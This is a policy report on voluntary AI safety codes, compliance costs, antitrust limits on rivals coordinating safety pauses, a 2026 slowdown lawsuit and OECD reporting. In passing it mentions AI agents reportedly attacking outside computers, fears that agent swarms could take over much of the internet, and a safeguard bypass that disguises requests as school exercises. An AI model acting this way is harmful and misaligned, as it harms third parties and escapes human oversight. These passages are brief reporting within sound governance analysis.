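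*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined what happened after Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. It followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

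This result matters for voluntary duties because it came from customers' choices. They had to decide which suppliers to trust, and many kept the large ones. Something similar could happen with the Hiroshima Code if banks or hospitals bought models only from developers with a long public report and a well-known auditor. A small developer that lacked these would lose the sale even though no law excluded it.

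American data suggest that the smallest firms don't always bear the heaviest relative burden of regulation. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses records of employees' occupations to estimate how much of their wage bill employers spend on following rules. The average was 1.34 percent. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Exemptions for small businesses may explain part of this pattern. If so, exemptions can shift the heaviest relative burden to medium-sized firms, including the challengers most likely to threaten an incumbent.

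#### Incumbents writing the rules

The suspicion that firms shape regulation in their own favour is older than the debate over AI rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. When Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency for powerful models to the US Senate in May 2023, critics saw an attempt to keep out competitors, although he also said that the rules should not burden small companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture at the expense of start-ups. Anthropic had supported California's new AI law, but that law reserves its heaviest duties for firms with large revenues, which weakens the accusation.

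Large firms have also opposed such duties. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill on frontier models, which the governor vetoed. In the consultation on Japan's Guidelines, BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, asked the ministries to remove independent external testing from the material on advanced systems. It argued that a separate team within the company could find risks without exposing trade secrets or information that could weaken security. If large companies had wanted costly duties as a barrier to smaller rivals, they might have defended this one. The ministries kept external testing in both later versions.

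BSA's comments do not rule out influence by large firms, since an incumbent can gain from a weak rule as well as from a strict one. Internal testing is cheap for a company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers. A start-up with 20 employees may find it hard to form a team independent of the people who built the model, so hiring an outside tester could be cheaper. Removing external testing might therefore have lowered costs for BSA's members without helping small developers much.

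BSA also advised against external audits, arguing that standards for AI audits were immature. Companies had few established ways to choose a reputable auditor or decide what the auditor should measure. This concern was reasonable in early 2024, and it affects competition because small companies may have to guess whether an auditor is good, while large ones can hire several experts to judge. Common audit standards would help, provided large companies do not write them alone.

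### Thresholds, lighter procedures and shared tools

Thresholds are the most direct answer to the charge that extra duties entrench large firms, since a firm outside the upper tier bears none of its costs. A rough calculation shows who can reach a compute threshold. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and rents for $2 an hour.

10^25 operations ÷ 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours ≈ $14 million

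10^26 operations ÷ 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $140 million

These sums cover only the training run, not staff, data or failed experiments. A $5 million compliance programme would equal about 36 percent of the cost of a training run at the EU's threshold, but less than 4 percent at the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. It would equal 1 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's heavier duties begin. The objection that extra duties entrench large firms is therefore somewhat persuasive against an upper tier that begins at 10^25 operations and fairly weak against one that begins at the higher figures, though it gets stronger as chips get cheaper.

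The Hiroshima Code has no such threshold, so a small developer cannot be sure that it is exempt. In its comments on the Japanese draft, BSA asked for a definition of advanced systems that included only the most capable models with a high risk of harm. This would suit BSA's members, many of which sell ordinary business software, and it would also protect many small firms.

Lighter procedures are another answer. The ministries advise firms setting up AI governance to consider the limits of their own resources as well as the severity and probability of the risks. CCIA praised a similar passage in the draft and asked the ministries to repeat the point throughout the text. The EU's Code of Practice also allows small and medium-sized developers to comply in simpler ways, and a simplified version of the OECD's questionnaire can reduce the paperwork of voluntary reporting.

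A lighter procedure is safe when it removes paperwork that contributes little to safety. A ten-person developer does not need a committee for every decision, and it can describe its tests in five pages where a large firm needs fifty. But it should still run the tests if its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because victims would suffer the same harm as from a large firm's model. If duties shrink with a firm's budget, investors could place the riskiest project in the smallest company to avoid them.

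Governments and industry groups can avoid this problem by making the duties cheaper to meet. Britain's AI safety institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, for free in 2024, so developers do not have to write such tools themselves. The Japan Digital Health Alliance, an industry body, wrote a set of checkpoints for health services that use generative AI. The ministries describe it in their appendix as a tool especially for start-ups and small firms. A shared checklist costs about the same to write however many firms use it, so sharing one is a good way to reduce each firm's fixed costs.

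Public money can also lower the larger barriers to entry. Japan's economy ministry pays part of the computing costs of selected developers through its GENIAC programme, and California's 2025 law sets up planning for a public computing cluster. These programmes do more for an open market than a sentence about fair competition, without weakening the safety duties. They also support CCIA's view that some goals for the whole market belong mainly to governments.

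The cost of voluntary safety duties is probably a minor barrier for a new developer of frontier models compared with the cost of chips, data and skilled staff. It could be a serious barrier for a small company just above a low threshold, or for an application company whose customers demand the same proof expected of frontier laboratories. The evidence does not support a general claim that safety duties entrench incumbents or that they are harmless to competition.

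### The Joint Commitment and smaller developers

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 fits the premise about incumbents better than the Hiroshima Code does. Six very large companies agreed on the text with the president and will update the standards together. No small developer signed. Some of the controls are also easier for large companies to adopt. For example, a corporation with outside directors normally has an independent board committee, but a start-up whose founders hold most of the board seats would have to reorganise to create one.

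The signatories bear the accord's costs. A smaller rival can ignore the four layers of controls and spend the money on its product, so in the short run the accord may help challengers. It could begin to exclude them if large customers or government buyers treated it as a minimum standard. Nvidia, which also signed, sells chips to the other signatories and to their rivals. If it gave priority to developers with the same system of audits, a voluntary safety standard would affect access to chips, the industry's most important input.

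Turning the promises into law, a possibility the signatories left open, would matter even more. A legislature that copied the text would extend rules that six incumbents had accepted for themselves to companies that had no part in writing them. It could avoid the worst effects by consulting smaller developers first, applying the full set of controls only above a high threshold, and accepting other arrangements that protect the public equally well. For instance, a small developer might replace the internal audit team and board committee with an outside auditor with the power to report directly to a regulator.

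## Cooperation between rivals on safety

Voluntary safety duties can put a careful developer at a disadvantage against a careless rival. Competitors could avoid this by agreeing to take the same precautions, but competition law forbids some agreements between competitors even when they are meant to improve safety. In 2026, AI companies asked the US government to relax these rules.

### Why a firm that complies alone can lose

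A game with two firms and invented numbers shows the problem. Each firm earns 10 before costs and decides whether to spend 2 on complying with a safety duty. If only one firm skips the duty, it takes 3 from its rival because it can sell sooner or more cheaply. Each firm that skips the duty also causes an expected loss of 4 for itself and 4 for its rival, for instance because an accident would scare customers away from the whole industry.

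| | Firm B complies | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A complies** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| **Firm A skips** | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If only A complies, it gets 10 − 2 − 3 − 4 = 1, while B gets 10 + 3 − 4 = 9. If neither complies, each gets 10 − 4 − 4 = 2.

A earns 1 more by skipping, whatever B does: 9 instead of 8 if B complies, and 2 instead of 1 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had complied. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies, none of which could slow down alone without falling behind.

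Any penalty above 1 makes compliance the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm that skips gets 7.5 if its rival complies, compared with 8 for complying, and 0.5 if its rival skips, compared with 1 for complying. If inspectors catch only one violation in five, the fine has to exceed 5 for the expected penalty to exceed 1. Customers can have a similar effect. If they distrusted careless firms enough that a firm skipping alone took less than 2 from its rival, compliance would be the better choice even without a fine.

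The model leaves out repeated play. If both firms comply at first, and each would answer a breach by skipping every year from then on, a firm that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 6 in each later year. Cheating then pays only if the firm values next year's profit at less than a seventh of this year's. This threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. A firm that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead may also care little about later years.

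Reputation is also left out, and it could favour the careful firm because a hospital or bank may avoid a developer with a bad record. Other omitted factors make the problem worse. The real industry has more than two firms, in several countries, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. Developers also disagree about how dangerous their models are. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that each may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

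### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have planned for careless rivals in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts and conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

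Google DeepMind stated in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its February 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other models already posed counted for less.

These clauses protect a careful firm from the worst result in the game, the payoff of 1. They also let the most careless developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far it may lower its own standards, but that limit still depends on what the rival does.

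In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 it removed the unilateral pause commitments. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

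Anthropic said it made the change because a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the magazine that the change showed that methods of controlling risk were falling behind the technology. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

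In the game, a firm that complies alone loses money but still removes half of the expected harm. Anthropic's argument requires the stronger assumption that a pause would remove much less, because rivals would soon build an equally dangerous model. That is plausible for a company with several close competitors, but less so for one with a clear lead. According to TIME, Anthropic still intended to delay development if it led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

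### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

By June 2026 Anthropic's research institute had written, in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, that the company expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. As Felstead notes, the essay set demanding conditions: well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check the others. The agreement would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

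In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 of them among the signatories. He quotes the statement's request that the US government support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

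Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing on September 12 that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that progress had accelerated since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers in July. He feared that a more capable swarm of such agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

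Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

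Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic would give its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. In this case, one firm's precaution encouraged another's, although evaluators cost little compared with a delayed product.

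Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Altman then announced that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

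Critics doubted both the motives and the plan. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) states the objection in its title. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. The halt shows that a company can stop alone, at least for a while, but not that it would accept a long delay while its rivals caught up.

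Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them up. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei's concern had not led Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. In terms of the game, evaluators can reveal that a firm has skipped its duty, but someone else has to penalize it.

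### When cooperation becomes unlawful

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. A firm that acts alone does not violate section 1, because there is no agreement.

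Safety is an uncertain defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Firms may argue that a safety agreement improves products or makes customers willing to buy them, but not that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry.

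EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition by object or by effect. "By object" means that experience shows the agreement to be so harmful that an authority need not prove its effects. An agreement can still be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to the benefit.
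- Substantial competition remains.

Japan's Anti-Monopoly Act prohibits firms from jointly restricting their business activities if doing so substantially restrains competition "contrary to the public interest". The Supreme Court ruled in a 1984 case on oil prices that the public interest normally means free competition itself, but it allowed exceptions where an agreement's benefits outweigh the harm and the agreement fits the Act's ultimate purpose. A safety agreement could qualify as an exception, but developers of advanced AI have no precedent to rely on.

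Official encouragement alone gives companies little protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), American oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court replied that only Congress could grant immunity. The same reasoning applies to information sharing under Action IV of the Hiroshima Code. It also applies to the Joint Commitment of September 2026, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. President Trump's signature on the commitment does not exempt those meetings from the Sherman Act.

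### Sharing threat reports

Developers already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Suppose one member discovers that criminals can get around its model's safeguards by disguising a request as a school exercise, and warns the others. An American court would apply the rule of reason and ask whether the exchange makes it easier to coordinate prices or output, which this warning does not. In 2014 the Department of Justice reviewed a planned service through which companies would share reports of cyberattacks but not competitively sensitive information such as prices, and said it did not intend to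 challenge the service.

The European Commission's guidelines similarly caution against sharing commercially sensitive information, such as future prices or plans, that reduces uncertainty about what competitors will do. This can apply even when only one firm discloses information, if its rivals accept it. In Japan, too, the main question would be whether the exchange helps firms restrict competition. In all three jurisdictions, a technical warning about misuse is the safest form of cooperation.

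Reports about dangerous capabilities need more care. If a developer warns that its unreleased model can find software flaws far better than any current product, rivals learn about its next product as well as about a risk. The developer could leave out the model's release date and price, or report through an independent body that removes names and passes on only what others need for their defences. The exchange could also harm competition by excluding small developers outside the Forum, who would be at a disadvantage if the reports became essential to running a safe service. The members should therefore give outsiders access on reasonable terms.

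### Agreeing a common test standard

A common standard could make developers' test results comparable and stop developers from choosing only the tests that their models pass. American courts generally judge such standards under the rule of reason, asking whether competitors wrote the standard fairly and on technical grounds, and whether those competitors used it to exclude anyone.

Companies can use safety as a pretext for excluding rivals. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring once recruited new members for a standards association and brought them to its annual meeting to vote against plastic pipes. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court denied them immunity from antitrust law. A large AI developer could do something similar by supporting a test that requires access to its own software.

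The European Commission's guidelines normally allow a standard if all affected firms can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A test that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum wrote in private would fall short on the first two conditions. The members could open the drafting to smaller developers and publish the reasons for each requirement.

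Japan has a precedent from the toy gun industry. A manufacturers' association set a safety limit on the power of air guns, then asked wholesalers and shops not to sell a competitor's guns, which exceeded it. In 1997, the Tokyo District Court accepted that such a standard could be lawful if its purpose was legitimate and its content and enforcement were reasonable. It still ruled against the association, some of whose own members had sold guns above the limit. AI developers would face a similar problem if they urged cloud companies to refuse a rival that failed a test they themselves applied loosely.

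Rivals also face much less legal risk when they agree on a minimum standard than when they agree on a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had used their cooperation on this technology, which protects health, to reach the agreement. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

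In the game, if a firm that skips its duty lowers each firm's payoff by only 0.5, because most of the harm falls on the public, two firms still get 8 each when both comply but 9 each when both skip the duty, so they gain by agreeing to be careless. Competition authorities therefore have a safety reason, as well as an economic one, to distrust private agreements on how much care an industry will take.

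### Agreeing to delay releases

An agreement to delay new models carries the highest legal risk, because competitors promise to withhold products that customers want. Felstead explains that a US court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it *per se*. To prove an unlawful agreement, a plaintiff would need evidence of the same features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals and consequences for cheating.

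In the EU, the treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" among its examples of prohibited conduct. The developers would probably need an exemption, which has four conditions. They could argue that consumers benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but they would also have to prove that every month of delay was indispensable. A three-month delay while the companies repair a known flaw would be easier to defend than a general promise to improve models more slowly. In Japan, they could invoke the public-interest exception, but the JFTC or a court might not accept it.

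Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the conflict in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), mainly under EU law. They assessed several forms of cooperation that others had proposed, including audits, exchanges of information and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI. They concluded that the antitrust risk depended heavily on how the cooperation was designed, and suggested ways to reduce it. The paper appeared before leading developers were publicly discussing a joint slowdown, so it is more useful for its general method than for assessing that proposal.

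In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in which evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and resume work when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk differs greatly between them:

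| Version | How the pause works | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, if the decisions are truly independent |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Medium to high: one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High: a court may condemn it *per se* |
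| Legal requirement | A regulator orders the pause | Low, because firms are obeying the law |

This ranking is almost the reverse of the one the game implies for voluntary schemes. The version that is easiest to defend in court leaves every firm free to continue, so developers have the least reason to trust it. Felstead notes that no leading developer paused after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause in 2023.

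### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this reduced the value of subscriptions. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers want triple damages and an injunction.

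The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies of other executives as acceptance, and Lehane's account of the weeks of joint work as confirmation. They cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky. They do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns.

They still have to show an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar conduct by competitors is not enough by itself. The claim against Musk's company looks weak. An executive can agree with a rival's opinion without promising to do anything, and according to Constantin, Musk's whole reply to the essay was "Dario is right". The claim against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is stronger if documents show that their joint work included the timing of training runs or releases,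 and much weaker if the companies discussed only security and tests.

American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, including for regulation, and the plaintiffs do not object to such petitions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). As of October 3, the court had not yet certified a class, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026). Even if the companies win, the case gives their lawyers a reason to discourage cooperation, including kinds that are probably legal.

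### Guidance, clearance, exemption or a public rule

The four main remedies differ in what they would permit and in who could still sue.

| Remedy | Could states or private plaintiffs still sue in the US? | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Yes | Threat reports and common tests | Courts need not follow it |
| Advance clearance | Yes | One specific plan | It covers only the facts that firms disclose |
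| Statutory exemption | Not within its scope | Cooperation that firms avoid for fear of lawsuits | Firms could use a broad one to hide a cartel |
| Public body sets the rule | Not over conduct the rule requires | Delays and other costly limits | It needs a statute and gives officials power over products |

In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into the subject. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, welcomed the inquiry and argued that the agencies should ask whether cooperation is likely to harm consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. That test would help firms that share threat reports, but it would be harder for firms that agree to a delay to pass, because a delay restricts output almost by definition.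 In Lawfare in March 2026, Felstead proposed that the agencies announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. He later asked them to explain when a pause would also qualify for that treatment.

Before carrying out a plan, firms can describe it to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of unnamed antitrust experts, found that most opposed an antitrust exemption but many would welcome guidance or prompt review letters. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". A letter would suit a common test standard, because firms can describe the standard fully in advance.

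Constantin notes that Europe abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and now expects firms to assess their own agreements. Since then, the European Commission has written only one soft safe harbour for competitors' standards, and it covers sustainability. The Commission can still give informal guidance on novel questions, which would certainly include a pause. In Japan, firms can consult the JFTC before they act. An international agreement might need a favourable answer from all three authorities.

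*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give AI developers a statutory exemption when they share threat information. The bill would not permit a joint delay. Sharing threat information is the form of cooperation with the lowest legal risk, so the bill would mainly remove the fear of private lawsuits.

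Amodei had called for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, but the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means building barriers against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could preserve their lead, especially if they also limited the computing power available to challengers.

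Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that, even without a new law, companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Under a 1984 statute, for example, companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. This protection would suit joint work on better safeguards, but not a promise to withhold products.

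If Congress did exempt delays, it could limit the exemption to a specific danger and a fixed period, and require government officials to attend the companies' meetings. The United States used a similar arrangement during the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies coordinated the supply of medical equipment under federal supervision. Smaller developers and customers should also have a chance to object before the companies act.

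A public body could set the rule by statute, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution but the least likely soon. If the law required developers to stop when a model crossed a danger threshold, they would not need an agreement with one another. In the game, a large enough penalty would also solve the problem. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing for cyber, biological and other severe risks and giving the government power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

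This remedy moves the danger of abuse from companies to officials. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026) points out that Amodei was seeking more power for regulators only months after the Trump administration targeted his company. A government could delay a model because it disliked the developer and cite safety as the reason. Published criteria, short deadlines and a right to appeal to a court would reduce that risk. They would also let a small developer challenge a decision that favoured a larger rival, which would be hard if competitors had set the limit in private.

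No American remedy would bind developers in China. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said he had been reluctant to do even that: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

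## Whether developers do what the guidance asks

The G7 appointed no inspectors to check that developers follow the Hiroshima Code. Evidence of whether they do comes from companies' reports to the OECD, researchers' scores of what companies publish, and a few decisions and accidents that became public. The company reports cover the most organisations but are the weakest evidence of what developers do.

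### How the Reporting Framework works

An organisation answers a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The first version had 39 questions under seven themes, which together cover the Code's eleven actions, including finding risks, labelling AI-generated content and funding safety research.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. Organisations that also commit to the Code appear with their logos under a "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD says this brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

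The only penalty is removal from that list. The OECD may delist an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. The last ground could give organisations some reason to act as they report. But the OECD does not verify the reports, so a journalist, customer or former employee would probably have to alert it to a mismatch.

Filing a report does not show that an organisation belongs in the upper tier. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an outside review of the first reports, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note that the OECD opened the process to anyone developing or deploying "advanced AI systems". The OECD defined these as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which describes almost any AI system, including a simple fraud filter.

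### Who has filed

Twenty-five organisations, nine of them Japanese, had filed reports by March 2026. By late November the total had reached 44, eleven of them Japanese, according to the OECD's public list. The list holds 60 reports because some organisations filed in both years.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
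| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The rise from 25 organisations to 44 is weak evidence that more developers of advanced AI are following the Code, because Cohere, a Canadian company, is the only well-known developer of large models to have joined in 2026. All of the net growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year, while the rest of the world produced 25 reports in each year. The French newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. A South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory, has filed twice.

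Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google filed in both years. Amazon filed only in 2025. Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, have never filed. Three of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment are missing from the G7's reporting system. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing too, but they are probably ineligible. An organisation has to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation, and China does none of these.

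The OECD also collected pledges to file reports, which are unusually easy to check. When it launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it. Six months later, about 20 of them had done so. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks were among those that had not. They could still file in time for the OECD's next analysis, which will include reports submitted by January 15, 2027. Anthropic filed a report even though it was not on the list of pledges.

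Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not filed again by late November, more than a year after their first reports. Under the pilot's rules they are overdue, though the launch announcement says only that organisations "are invited" to update their reports annually. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the questionnaire had completed it.

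### What the reports contain

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analysed the first 20 reports. The OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. Many organisations described adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, and used AI tools to help understand how their models behave. Larger technology firms tended to report more advanced practices.

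These findings concern what organisations wrote. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire was loosely structured, and that organisations often named EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. This makes it harder to credit the Hiroshima Code for the practices they reported, since a company that tests its models to satisfy the AI Act can describe the same tests to the OECD with little extra work.

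Bogen and colleagues read 24 first-round reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, one focused on particular models, and ten did both. A reader comparing how two developers test their best models may therefore find a model-by-model account from one and a general policy from the other.

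The length of a report did not reflect how advanced the developer's systems were. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's report at 60 pages and Anthropic's at 10, while MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22. Some of the leading model developers answered briefly and linked to documents they had already published. Others wrote at length about policies and institutions but were vague about how the policies work in practice. The reviewers found it paradoxical that the companies with the most scrutiny and the most staff could give less detail. Another drawback of links is that a company can change the linked page after it has filed.

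The more serious problem is that most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in use from those they were planning or trying out. They also described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results. This was partly because of how the questions were worded. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which encouraged a yes with a general description.

Two developers' published reports could look the same even if the developers respond to red-teaming very differently. Both could truthfully report that outsiders red-team every major model. But one might hire a firm for three days, find that 400 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and release the model anyway, while the other delays the release until only 10 succeed.

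Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of a report have been independently audited, who audited them and what they found. They also suggest asking how independent safety teams are from commercial pressure and who makes decisions in high-risk situations. The companies may resist closer comparison. When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations, some objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

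### Version 2.0 and the 2026 reports

The OECD addressed some of these complaints in version 2.0. It distinguishes model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions that fit its role. Several questions now have both tick boxes and space for a description, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. Version 2.0 also adds questions about AI agents, and its simpler format is meant to attract small and medium-sized firms. The OECD still does not check the answers, although that change would matter most for compliance.

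OECD staff have begun to review the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from November 23, introduces them, and a fuller analysis is due after the January deadline. A second article, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, gives the first useful counts:

- 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents.
- 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
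- 16 describe how they handle agents in risk management over a system's whole life.
- 8 describe risk assessments that go beyond the model to its tools, data, memory and connections to other systems.

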